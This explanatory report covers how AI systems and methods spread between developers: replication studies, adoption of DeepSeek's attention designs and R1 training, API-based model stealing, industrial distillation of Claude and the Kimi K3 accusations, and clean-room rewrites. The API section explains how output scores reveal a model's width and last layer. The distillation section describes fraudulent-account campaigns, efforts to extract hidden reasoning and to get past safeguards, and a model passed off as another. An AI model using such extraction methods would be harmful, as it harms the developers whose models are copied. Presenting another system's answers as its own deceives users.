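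Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, against 26.6 percent for o1. The model was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. The task is hard even for specialists, whose best attempts earned less than half the credit in 48 hours with the paper and the authors' clarifications.

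Those scores are out of date, because the agents tested used models from 2024 and early 2025. Later results on the code-only version don't show directly whether agents have become better at full replication. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for instance, used a subset of that version and limited the standard agents to an hour. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between scores on the full and code-only versions.

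More recent agents have beaten people at a related task, finding good training settings. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents work on a version of the NanoGPT contest that let them change how the model was trained but not its architecture. The goal was to reach a set level of performance in as few training steps as possible. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

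The agents' tuning produced an improvement of only 2 percent, but papers often leave out this kind of tuning, and a rebuilder could use agents to fill the gap. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used around 14,000 chip-hours, more than 500 times what Karpathy needed in January 2026 to train a model better than GPT-2. Agents can make up for missing expertise, but a group short of chips gains much less from them.

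### Comparing the cases

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders had at first | Paper, smallest model's weights | Paper with training settings | Paper with pseudocode and settings, public data, a website for running it |
| Rebuild | OpenGPT-2 | OPT-175B | Boltz-1 |
| Who built it | Two master's students, with colleagues at Brown | Meta | A team led from MIT |
| Time after the paper | 6 months | 23 months | 6 months |
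| Compute cost | About $50,000 | About $6 million, including experiments | – |
| Remaining shortfall | Little, by perplexity | About 2 percent lower accuracy | Well behind on antibodies |

Averaging these times would not give a reliable forecast. All three systems were famous and many people wanted their own versions, so the cases leave out systems that nobody tried or managed to rebuild. The times are counted from each paper's publication, but the rebuilders may have started months later. "Rebuilt" also means something different in each column, because perplexity, test accuracy and the fit between two molecules are not comparable measures.

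None of the groups that rebuilt these systems worked from a description alone. The Brown students had Grover's code, Meta had several years' worth of public tools for training large models, and the AlphaFold 3 groups could build on earlier open work on protein structure. A group rebuilding a system with a completely new design would have less existing work to use.

GPT-3 took the longest to rebuild and was far more expensive to train than GPT-2, which fits Cottier's view that computing power was the main obstacle. AlphaFold 3 had the most detailed description and was among the quickest to rebuild, which suggests that documentation matters too. But the cases also differ in field, date and the resources of the people who tried to rebuild them, and three cases are too few to separate these effects.

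## How do published architectures and training methods spread between competing developers?

Competing developers usually take one component that solves a problem they have and build it into their next model, rather than rebuild a whole system. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), a memory-saving design from DeepSeek, is a good example because some of the companies that adopted it published how well it worked for them.

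### How latent attention saves memory

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens when it generates a new one. In every layer, the network computes a query for the newest token, and a key and a value for each earlier token. It compares the query with the keys to determine how much weight to give each earlier token, then combines the values using those weights. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the software stores them in a key-value cache rather than recalculating them. The cache grows with every token and can limit the length of text the model can handle.

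Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units known as heads. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads per layer, with 128 numbers per head, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. In the standard design, every head stores its own key and value for each token:

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token per layer

MLA stores a summary instead. The network multiplies its 7,168-number representation of the token by a learned matrix, which reduces it to 512 numbers. Other learned matrices can expand those 512 numbers into keys and values for all 128 heads. The method for marking a token's position doesn't work with this compression, so the model keeps the position in a separate 64-number key that all the heads share:

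512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token per layer

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores about 57 times fewer numbers per token than the standard design. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so at two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens would take up about 512 gigabytes in the standard design and 9 gigabytes with MLA.

Most of DeepSeek's competitors, however, used grouped-query attention instead of the standard design. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) puts DeepSeek-V3's cache at 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 192 to 328 for models with grouped-query attention. A competitor thinking of switching could therefore expect a cache 2.7 to 4.7 times smaller, rather than 57 times smaller.

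### How long competitors took to adopt it

DeepSeek introduced MLA with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. Other developers took it up over the next two years:

| Model | Developer | Release | Months after DeepSeek-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3-4B | OpenBMB | September 2024 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 14 |
| LongCat-Flash | Meituan | September 2025 | 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | December 2025 | 19 |
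| GLM-5 | Z.ai | February 2026 | 21 |
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam | March 2026 | 22 |

Most of the dates come from *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which includes an inventory of 59 model releases. The date for Mistral Large 3 comes from *Frontier models need only one text* (2026).

These gaps are weak evidence of how long it takes to understand or program MLA. A developer normally chooses the attention design before a large training run, so a company that read the paper just after starting a run might wait a year for its next chance. DeepSeek was also much less famous in May 2024 than after V3 and R1. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) points out in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that Kimi K2 is a scaled-up version of V3 and that Mistral Large 3 also adopted V3's architecture. Moonshot's delay was only seven months if counted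 from V3's release in December 2024.

DeepSeek's next attention design spread faster. DeepSeek Sparse Attention adds a small network, the indexer, which uses little compute to score all the earlier tokens and pick the 2,048 most relevant. The main attention then processes only those, or 1.6 percent of a 128,000-token text. DeepSeek released an experimental model with this design in September 2025 and the finished *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) in December, along with open code that specified the details. Z.ai released GLM-5, which uses the design, on 12 February 2026, less than five months after the experimental release.

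One reason for the speed is that a developer can add sparse attention to a model it has already trained. The developer first trains the indexer to imitate the full attention, then trains the whole model a little further with most earlier tokens ignored. Z.ai reports in *GLM-5* (2026) that its second stage took 20 billion tokens, compared with DeepSeek's 943.7 billion, and that the resulting model performed about as well as the original on long texts. Z.ai trained GLM-5's base model on 28.5 trillion tokens in all, so the second stage added less than 0.1 percent. It isn't clear how much DeepSeek's paper helped Z.ai use fewer tokens, since DeepSeek may have used more than it needed.

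Other developers soon began to fix the design's main weakness. The indexer still has to compare every token with every earlier one, so in very long texts it can require more computation than the attention calculation it was meant to reduce. Meituan's *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) tackles this problem, as does *IndexCache* (2026), which lets several layers share one set of selected tokens. Z.ai used IndexCache in GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In August, the Korean company SK Telecom published its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that combines DeepSeek's indexer with a form of attention from Alibaba's Qwen researchers.

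### Fitting someone else's design into a model

A published component may not work well with the rest of the adopter's system. When Z.ai first tried MLA, its test model scored 48.9 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 53.3 with grouped-query attention. DeepSeek had trained V3 with AdamW, the usual optimizer (the rule for turning measured errors into weight changes), but Z.ai was using a newer one, Muon. Z.ai's engineers changed Muon to update each attention head separately, and the score rose to 51.8. They also found that DeepSeek had chosen its number of heads to suit Nvidia's H800 chip, so they cut the number by a third and made each head larger.

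MLA is also harder to program and to serve than grouped-query attention, and it may not suit small models. Raschka has heard from colleagues that grouped-query attention seems to work better below about 100 billion weights. The Indian company Sarvam built two models in the same period, using grouped-query attention for the one with 30 billion weights and MLA for the one with 105 billion. OpenBMB, the earliest adopter in the table, went back to grouped-query attention in its later small models. These examples fit the idea that the better choice depends on model size, but none of them is a comparison of the two designs across a range of sizes.

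### Ideas that DeepSeek took from others

The optimizer Muon came out of the NanoGPT contest in 2024, when it had only been used on small models. In February 2025, researchers at Moonshot showed that it also worked at a larger scale by training Moonlight, a 16-billion-weight model, on 5.7 trillion tokens. They found it about twice as efficient as the usual type of optimizer, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). In a separate test on models with latent attention, Muon needed 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's compute to reach the same performance (*Muon*, 2025).

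DeepSeek adopted Muon for its V4 models and credited both the inventor and Moonshot's researchers in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which appeared 16 months after Moonshot's paper. V4 was DeepSeek's first flagship trained from scratch since V3, so the company had no obvious chance to switch earlier. By September 2026 DeepSeek was also updating attention heads separately, much as Z.ai had done to make MLA, a DeepSeek design, work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) cites GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as further evidence that this helps.

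DeepSeek's V4 also borrowed hyper-connections, which widen the path that carries information from one layer to the next. ByteDance researchers published the idea in 2024. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers, so it added a mathematical constraint to keep the signals from growing out of control. Raschka recounts in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* that DeepSeek tested the constrained version on a 27-billion-weight model and published the results on 31 December 2025, before using it in V4.

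DeepSeek's V4 replaced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with new attention designs that merge the cache entries for neighbouring tokens. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 10 percent of the cache that V3.2 did. Z.ai had adopted MLA four months before DeepSeek described its replacement. Developers who wait for a competitor to prove a design may be a generation behind by the time they use it.

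### Why publication doesn't guarantee adoption

MiniMax spent more than a year trying to make a different design work, one based on linear attention. Linear attention compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size memory, so the computation for each new token doesn't grow with the length of the text, but the model can no longer look up a particular earlier word. MiniMax therefore used a hybrid, with one layer of standard attention after every seven linear ones. *MiniMax-01* (2025) reported that the hybrid was better than standard attention at retrieving information from a text. MiniMax used the hybrid again that June for its reasoning model, MiniMax-M1.

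MiniMax went back to full attention for M2, released in October 2025, after using a hybrid of full and linear attention. MiniMax explains in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) that the hybrid had seemed as good on standard tests, but larger hybrid models were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The software for linear attention was also less mature. When Z.ai replaced half the attention layers in a 9-billion-weight model with Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear attention that Alibaba uses, the model's score on a test of long texts fell from 75.3 to 64.0.

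Competitors drew different conclusions. In February 2026, Ant Group released a model that combined MLA with Lightning Attention, the type MiniMax had just abandoned. Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both use three linear attention layers for every layer that can look up individual tokens. MiniMax's result may depend on its particular kind of linear attention or its ratio of layers, so other developers had reason to run their own tests. Tan and colleagues found that the developers in their inventory had not converged on a single attention design, even though each could read about the others' designs.

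### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Training methods can spread in the same way. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the announcement, said that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. It also included graphs showing that o1 improved with more training and more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the data or the amount of compute, and it hid the raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

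After o1's preview, competitors knew that the approach worked, and that was enough for some of them to develop their own reasoning models. DeepSeek previewed its model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1's preview, it released R1 with its weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, describing how it was trained.

The basic recipe was surprisingly simple. DeepSeek took the V3 base model and gave it problems with answers that a program could check, such as mathematics and coding tasks. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and the program scored them. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compared each answer with the rest of its group:

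advantage = (answer's score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four answers out of 16 are correct and earn one point each, while the rest earn nothing. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the reasoning in the correct answers more likely. This process alone raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. DeepSeek then added worked examples and further rounds of training to make the reasoning readable and the model more generally useful. The finished model, R1, scored 79.8 percent.

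DeepSeek also described two methods it had tried but had trouble scaling up. One was searching through a tree of possible steps, and the other was using a second model to grade each step. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on one or the other. DeepSeek cautioned that others might still succeed with them. OpenAI's announcement had given no such guidance, so anyone following it might have spent months on the same two ideas.

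### How close the R1 replications came

The first replications appeared within days:

| Project | Date in 2025 | Model size | Method | Reported compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | 24 January | 3 billion | Reinforcement learning | Under $30 | Learned number puzzles only |
| s1 | 31 January | 32 billion | Distillation from a Google model | 7 H100-hours | 56.7 on AIME |
| Open-R1 | 10 February | 7 billion | Distillation from R1 | – | Just below DeepSeek's own 7-billion-weight version in mathematics |
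| DeepScaleR | 10 February | 1.5 billion | Reinforcement learning on a model distilled from R1 | About $4,500 | 43.1 on AIME |
| DAPO | March | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | – | 50 on AIME |

None of these projects rebuilt R1. TinyZero, by Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley, followed the basic recipe most closely, but its model learned little beyond combining numbers to reach a target. The project showed that a student could watch a small model learn to check its own work for about $30, but not that a general reasoning model could be trained for that amount.

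The s1 model drew little on DeepSeek's training method. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an Alibaba model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. The run took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost less than $20 at $2 per chip-hour. The model scored 56.7 on AIME, well below the 72.6 of DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so each question is worth 3.3 points and small differences in score between these models mean little.

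Hugging Face started Open-R1 to fill in what DeepSeek had withheld, mainly the training data and code. It first generated 800,000 solutions with R1, which took several days on 512 H100 chips. A small model trained on them scored 90.6 on MATH-500, a mathematics test, compared with 91.6 for DeepSeek's. This reproduced only the distillation step, not R1's reinforcement learning.

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a project by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, provides the best evidence of gaps in DeepSeek's paper. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47 on AIME after applying reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. The DAPO researchers started from the same model and used GRPO, but at first they reached only 30. They reached 50 after working out several fixes, and then published their code and data. Even a well-funded company with access to the published method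 had to work out some of the details itself.

The cheap results may also be partly due to Alibaba's Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that training a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards mostly failed to improve other companies' models. The training apparently brought out abilities that the Qwen model already had, so a replication that works on Qwen may not work on other models.

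### What the disclosures saved

Publication saved other developers the most effort in searching for methods. A company that read about MLA didn't have to invent it and could see how DeepSeek compared it with the alternatives. Readers of the R1 paper learned that a simple method was enough and that two more complicated ones had caused trouble. No one has measured how many months or dollars this saved, because the companies don't publish what they would have tried otherwise. DAPO's delay and Z.ai's difficulties with MLA suggest that adopters still had to do a fair amount of testing.

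The disclosures saved much less on training runs. GLM-5's base model took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, estimated at six operations per weight per token. That is twice as many as DeepSeek-V3, even though GLM-5 used DeepSeek's attention designs. Z.ai also had to collect and filter its own data. A better design lets a developer get more from its compute, but the developer may use the gain to train a larger model.

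Reasoning training was cheap only for developers that already had a good base model. DeepSeek later reported spending $294,000 to turn V3 into R1, about a twentieth of what it reported for training V3. MiniMax, which already had a large model of its own, released a reasoning model five months after R1. It spent about $535,000 on the reinforcement learning, according to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), but it had first trained the base model on a further 7.5 trillion tokens.

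Closed developers can use all this work without publishing anything in return. OpenAI may have had little to learn from R1's basic method, since its research chief, Mark Chen, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. But a published paper on attention or optimizers is as useful to OpenAI or Anthropic as to Z.ai, and perhaps more so if they have more chips. Outsiders can't tell how often closed developers use published work. Tan and colleagues' inventory covers 14 model families, all of which include open-weight models, and it leaves out GPT, Claude and Gemini because their developers don't disclose the designs.

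## What can outsiders learn from a model that stays behind an API?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights and designs of their best models secret, but they sell the models' answers. Outsiders can study those answers to infer a model's design, or train another model to imitate them. Researchers have learned very little about design this way, but imitation happens on a huge scale and led to a public dispute between the American and Chinese governments in 2026.

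### How output scores reveal a network's width

A language model generates each token by first scoring every token in its vocabulary. The network's last layer computes these scores from the hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. The length of that list is the network's width. The smallest LLaMA has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its last layer turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores.

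Because all the scores come from so few numbers, they can't vary independently. If a network had a width of only two, its scores for any third prompt would be a mixture of its scores for the first two, however large the vocabulary. With a width of 4,096, the same thing happens after 4,096 prompts. An outsider can therefore find the width by counting how many sets of scores they can collect before every new set is a mixture of earlier ones.

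Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact to measure commercial models. The companies' APIs didn't return full sets of scores, but OpenAI and Google offered optional features that let the researchers reconstruct them. With OpenAI's permission, they tested five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
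|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers recovered the whole last layer only for ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. Even those recovered layers matched the real weights only after a change of coordinates, because many combinations of last layer and hidden state produce identical scores.

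The last layer is a small part of a model. In the smallest LLaMA, it has about 131 million of the 7 billion weights (4,096 × 32,000), or 2 percent. In the 65-billion-weight LLaMA, the share is 0.4 percent. Width used to be a fair guide to a model's total size, but mixture-of-experts designs have weakened the link. DeepSeek-V3 has ten times as many weights as the largest LLaMA but a slightly smaller width, 7,168 compared with 8,192. A competitor who knew the width would also have learned nothing about latent attention or Muon, the sort of ideas that developers have taken from one another's papers.

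Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the method harder or more expensive to use. The method cost about ten times as much if customers couldn't combine two optional features. Removing the features would have been safer, but customers had legitimate uses for them. Another research team discovered the same weakness around the same time, so keeping it secret would probably not have protected the companies for long.

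The researchers saw no obvious way to get past the last layer, because the rest of the network isn't a simple linear calculation. In a later note, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) argues that the obstacle is more basic. In Khilar's toy network, which had a width of 64, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix of the second-to-last layer could change without altering any output, so no number of queries would reveal them. That share is so high partly because the toy's inputs varied in only eight of the 64 possible directions. A real model receives much more varied inputs, so a smaller share of its weights may be hidden. Khilar leaves a proof for realistic networks to future work.

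Weights that never affect the output hardly matter to someone who only wants a model that gives the same answers. That person can train a different network to imitate the original without recovering it.

### Distillation on an industrial scale

Helen Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) explained that developers cannot use distillation to steal a model wholesale, but can use it to speed up or skip parts of their own training. The teacher model can write worked answers for the student to imitate. It can also invent practice tasks or grade the student's attempts, which helps the student without having it copy any of the teacher's text.

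In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using its Claude models in all these ways. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to use Claude's outputs to train competing models. A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September with newer counts and more companies:

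| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – | Coding agents, tool use |
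| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Reasoning, cybersecurity |

Anthropic discovered MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A distiller can evidently start collecting a new model's outputs almost immediately, so most of the delay in copying it must come from training on those outputs and testing the result.

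The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a developer gained. The s1 project got a strong mathematics model from 1,000 examples, so even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report could have been useful. The later counts also include a lot of traffic that wasn't simply training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It kept at least some of those answers for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected from Claude.

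Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations because the companies it names are its competitors. It also has a political interest, since it argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it had long supported. Its attributions rest largely on its own account records, which outsiders can't check. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns against their models, as Toner notes, but they also compete with the Chinese developers.

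### What a student model picks up

DeepSeek ran something close to a controlled test of distillation in its work on R1. It trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's outputs and another of the same size with reinforcement learning. The model trained on R1's outputs scored about 25 points higher on the AIME mathematics competition.

The student learned from R1's full written reasoning, which companies selling closed models usually try to hide from customers, as OpenAI did with o1. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning to make the transcripts less useful for training. This is probably why several of the campaigns focused on getting Claude to write out its full reasoning, and some of those attempts succeeded.

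A model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's style without its views. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment in which researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several sources, removed any that mentioned AI models or companies, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. After learning from Claude Sonnet 4's answers, OLMo-3-32B claimed to be Claude in 52.8 percent of its replies to questions about its identity, compared with 2.8 percent after learning from human-written answers. When the researchers rewrote Claude's answers in caveman English, the effect almost disappeared in two of the three models they tried. Claude's style was apparently enough to bring out associations that the models already had from their original training data.

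The researchers also fine-tuned a large Qwen model on Claude's answers, which raised its rate of claiming to be Claude from 4.0 to 40.3 percent. Its positions on sensitive Chinese topics didn't shift toward Claude's. It still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five answers on the subject, whereas Claude described Taiwan's status as contested. Distillation may still be able to change a model's views, since the training set was small and probably contained little about Chinese politics. The experiment also used only one training run for each teacher-student pair.

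Z.ai's GLM 5.2 seems to have learned an exaggerated version of Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* found that when GLM was told it was Claude, it used the phrase "I appreciate" in 61 percent of its answers, up from 11 percent. The real Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 1 percent. On questions that Chinese models normally avoid, GLM's share of uncensored answers also rose, from 17 to 85 percent. But describing its developer as a Western laboratory had nearly the same effect in some tests, so this change may have little to do with Claude.

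A student model can learn only from the answers its teacher model gives. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Z.ai tried to distil the cybersecurity abilities of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Anthropic reports that Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt, and that Z.ai switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it considered their safeguards weaker. General reasoning is harder to protect this way because ordinary customers need it. Anthropic also says, without giving figures, that it found in its own experiments that distilling a frontier model's reasoning can improve a student's dangerous biological or cyber abilities, even if the examples hardly touch on those subjects.

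### The accusation over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot launched K3, the White House science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 on a large scale. He also said that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train K3.

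Users had already noticed K3 calling itself Claude. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, researchers asked K3 on 17 July what it was, with no other instructions, and it claimed to be Claude in four of ten attempts. None of the six other models they tested claimed a false identity in the same way. Three days later K3 called itself Kimi every time, so the researchers suspected that Moonshot had made a fix on its servers. The study also describes tests by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who got K3 to produce dated version names of Claude models, including that of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. He found that the results depended heavily on how he phrased the question, and most of the false claims came from a single phrasing.

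These answers have several possible explanations. Moonshot may have trained K3 on Claude's outputs, as Anthropic says it did with earlier models. K3 may also have learned the name from web pages, which now contain a lot of text by and about Claude. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes claims to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese. Some answers may also have come from Claude itself, since Moonshot forwarded requests to Claude from some people who thought they were talking to Kimi. But forwarding doesn't easily explain the version names, because Claude models don't use them when describing themselves.

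None of this points to Fable 5 in particular. Greenblatt's example is the name of an older model, and even that doesn't identify the teacher, because the students in the fine-tuning experiment mostly output the names of older and better-known models than their teachers. K3 doesn't write much like Claude either. On questions that encouraged lying, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened with a phrase such as "I want to be direct with you" 88 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for K3. K3's punctuation was closer to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Greenblatt thought its hidden reasoning resembled that of OpenAI's models too. K3's training data may well have included text from several companies' models.

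Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied to the White House that K3 launched only 15 days after Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, and joked that training a frontier model that quickly would be a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Other critics quoted in the article objected that the US government had offered no justification and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

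Fifteen days is far too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch. Epoch AI estimates that a new training run takes about three months. But fifteen days could be long enough to collect some of Fable's answers and use them in a final round of fine-tuning. MiniMax redirected its traffic within a day, and the s1 researchers fine-tuned their much smaller model in 26 minutes. Fable is therefore unlikely to have contributed much to K3's basic abilities, though a late contribution can't be ruled out. The short interval also doesn't rebut Anthropic's claim, made five months before K3 came out, that Moonshot distilled earlier Claude models.

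China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July, when US officials were threatening sanctions. Its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) repeated the point about the short interval, called the accusations baseless and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry gave no evidence for that last claim, and it has an interest in protecting Chinese companies from sanctions.

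The accusation became more specific on 8 September, when the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about six Chinese developers. The advisory alleges that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable to train K3, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. None of the six companies replied to questions from The Next Web, which published *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, and a Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations.

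Anthropic's September report doesn't support the claim about Fable. It says Moonshot sent the vast majority of the forwarded requests to Claude Opus models. The only distillation case it covers that involved Fable or the related Mythos models was Z.ai's attempt on Fable. The US agencies may have information that Anthropic didn't publish, but the public evidence that Moonshot distilled Opus is much stronger than the evidence that it distilled Fable. The US government also has political reasons to press the case, as it competes with China over AI and was about to hold talks with Beijing on AI security. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* suggests the talks probably explain the advisory's timing.

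### How much of a model's ability could distillation explain?

The joint advisory calls distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop models. Toner took a different view in April, when she told senators that public information didn't show how much distillation helped Chinese developers, and that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they could follow American companies so closely. She thought other factors, including innovation by Chinese researchers and theft by other means, mattered at least as much. The advisory came out later and was written with access to intelligence, but the scale of a distillation campaign doesn't show how much it improved the resulting models.

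According to The Next Web, the advisory alleges that Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. Even ten billion tokens would be less than 0.04 percent of the 28.5 trillion used in GLM-5's base training. But the outputs are more valuable than their volume suggests, since the models distilled from R1 improved a great deal with only about 4 billion tokens of examples.

Distillation on this scale can plausibly explain much of a model's skill at reasoning, coding or using tools, which developers mostly add after the base model is finished. It can't easily explain the base model, because Moonshot still had to design K3, obtain the chips and train it on a very large amount of other text. The size of the student model also matters, since R1's smallest student performed far worse than the larger ones.

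Developers' reported costs may also look too low if they relied on distillation. According to the advisory, DeepSeek's published figure for training V3 leaves out what it spent acquiring data through distillation. The figure also omits research and trial runs.

A company that depends on a competitor's outputs is also vulnerable to losing access to them. In an April memo, Kratsios suggested that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A model keeps the skills it has already learned, so any loss would show up in later models, when the developer needed a stronger teacher.

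Measuring the effect directly would require training the same base model twice, with and without the collected exchanges. Moonshot could do this for K3 but has no obvious reason to publish the result. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved reasoning, coding and tool use with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected. It hasn't said how large the improvement was or which student models it used, so nobody outside the company can apply the finding to K3.

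## What is clean-room reimplementation, and what has AI changed about it?

People use a model through ordinary software, and programmers can often rebuild that software without copying the original code. Clean-room reimplementation is the most cautious way to do this. Computer companies used it in the 1980s to reproduce what a competitor's program did without infringing its copyright. AI agents can now rewrite some programs in days instead of months, but the best-known AI rewrites lacked the strict separation that a clean room requires.

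### The two-team procedure

The classic example is the BIOS (basic input/output system) of the IBM PC, which went on sale in 1981. The BIOS was a small program, stored on a chip, that started the computer and let other programs use the keyboard, screen and disks. Other companies could buy most of the PC's parts from IBM's suppliers, but to run the same software they needed a BIOS that behaved like IBM's. IBM owned the copyright on the code and had printed it in a technical manual, so if a programmer who had read the manual wrote a BIOS, IBM could accuse them of copying.

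A clean-room project deals with this problem by using two teams:

1. The first team studies the original program and tests how it behaves.
2. That team writes a specification of what the program does. For a BIOS, one entry might say that when a program makes a certain request and supplies a character, the character must appear on the screen.
3. A lawyer or other reviewer removes anything in the specification that repeats the original code.
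4. The second team, whose members have never seen the original code, writes a new program from the specification. Its questions go through the reviewer, and everyone keeps records.
5. Testers run existing software on the new program and describe any failures to the second team, which fixes them without looking at the original.

Compaq announced a compatible computer in November 1982, 15 months after IBM launched the PC. Phoenix Technologies also wrote a clean-room BIOS and began licensing it to other manufacturers in 1984, so those companies could sell compatible machines without repeating the work.

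### What copyright covers

Copyright protects how a programmer expresses something in code, but not the idea behind it or the function it performs. To prove infringement, the owner has to show that someone copied protected material. Courts often infer copying from access to the original together with substantial similarity. If the second team never had access, any similarities probably arose because the two programs do the same job.

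*Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) shows how this works. About 30 percent of one Altai program came from code that a programmer had taken from his former employer. When Altai found out, it locked the code away and had eight programmers who hadn't worked on that version rewrite the affected parts, which took about six months. Altai had to pay damages for the first version, but a federal appeals court found that the rewrite didn't infringe. The court excluded ideas, standard techniques and anything dictated by function, then compared what was left. That can include a program's structure, so a rewrite can still infringe even if every line has changed.

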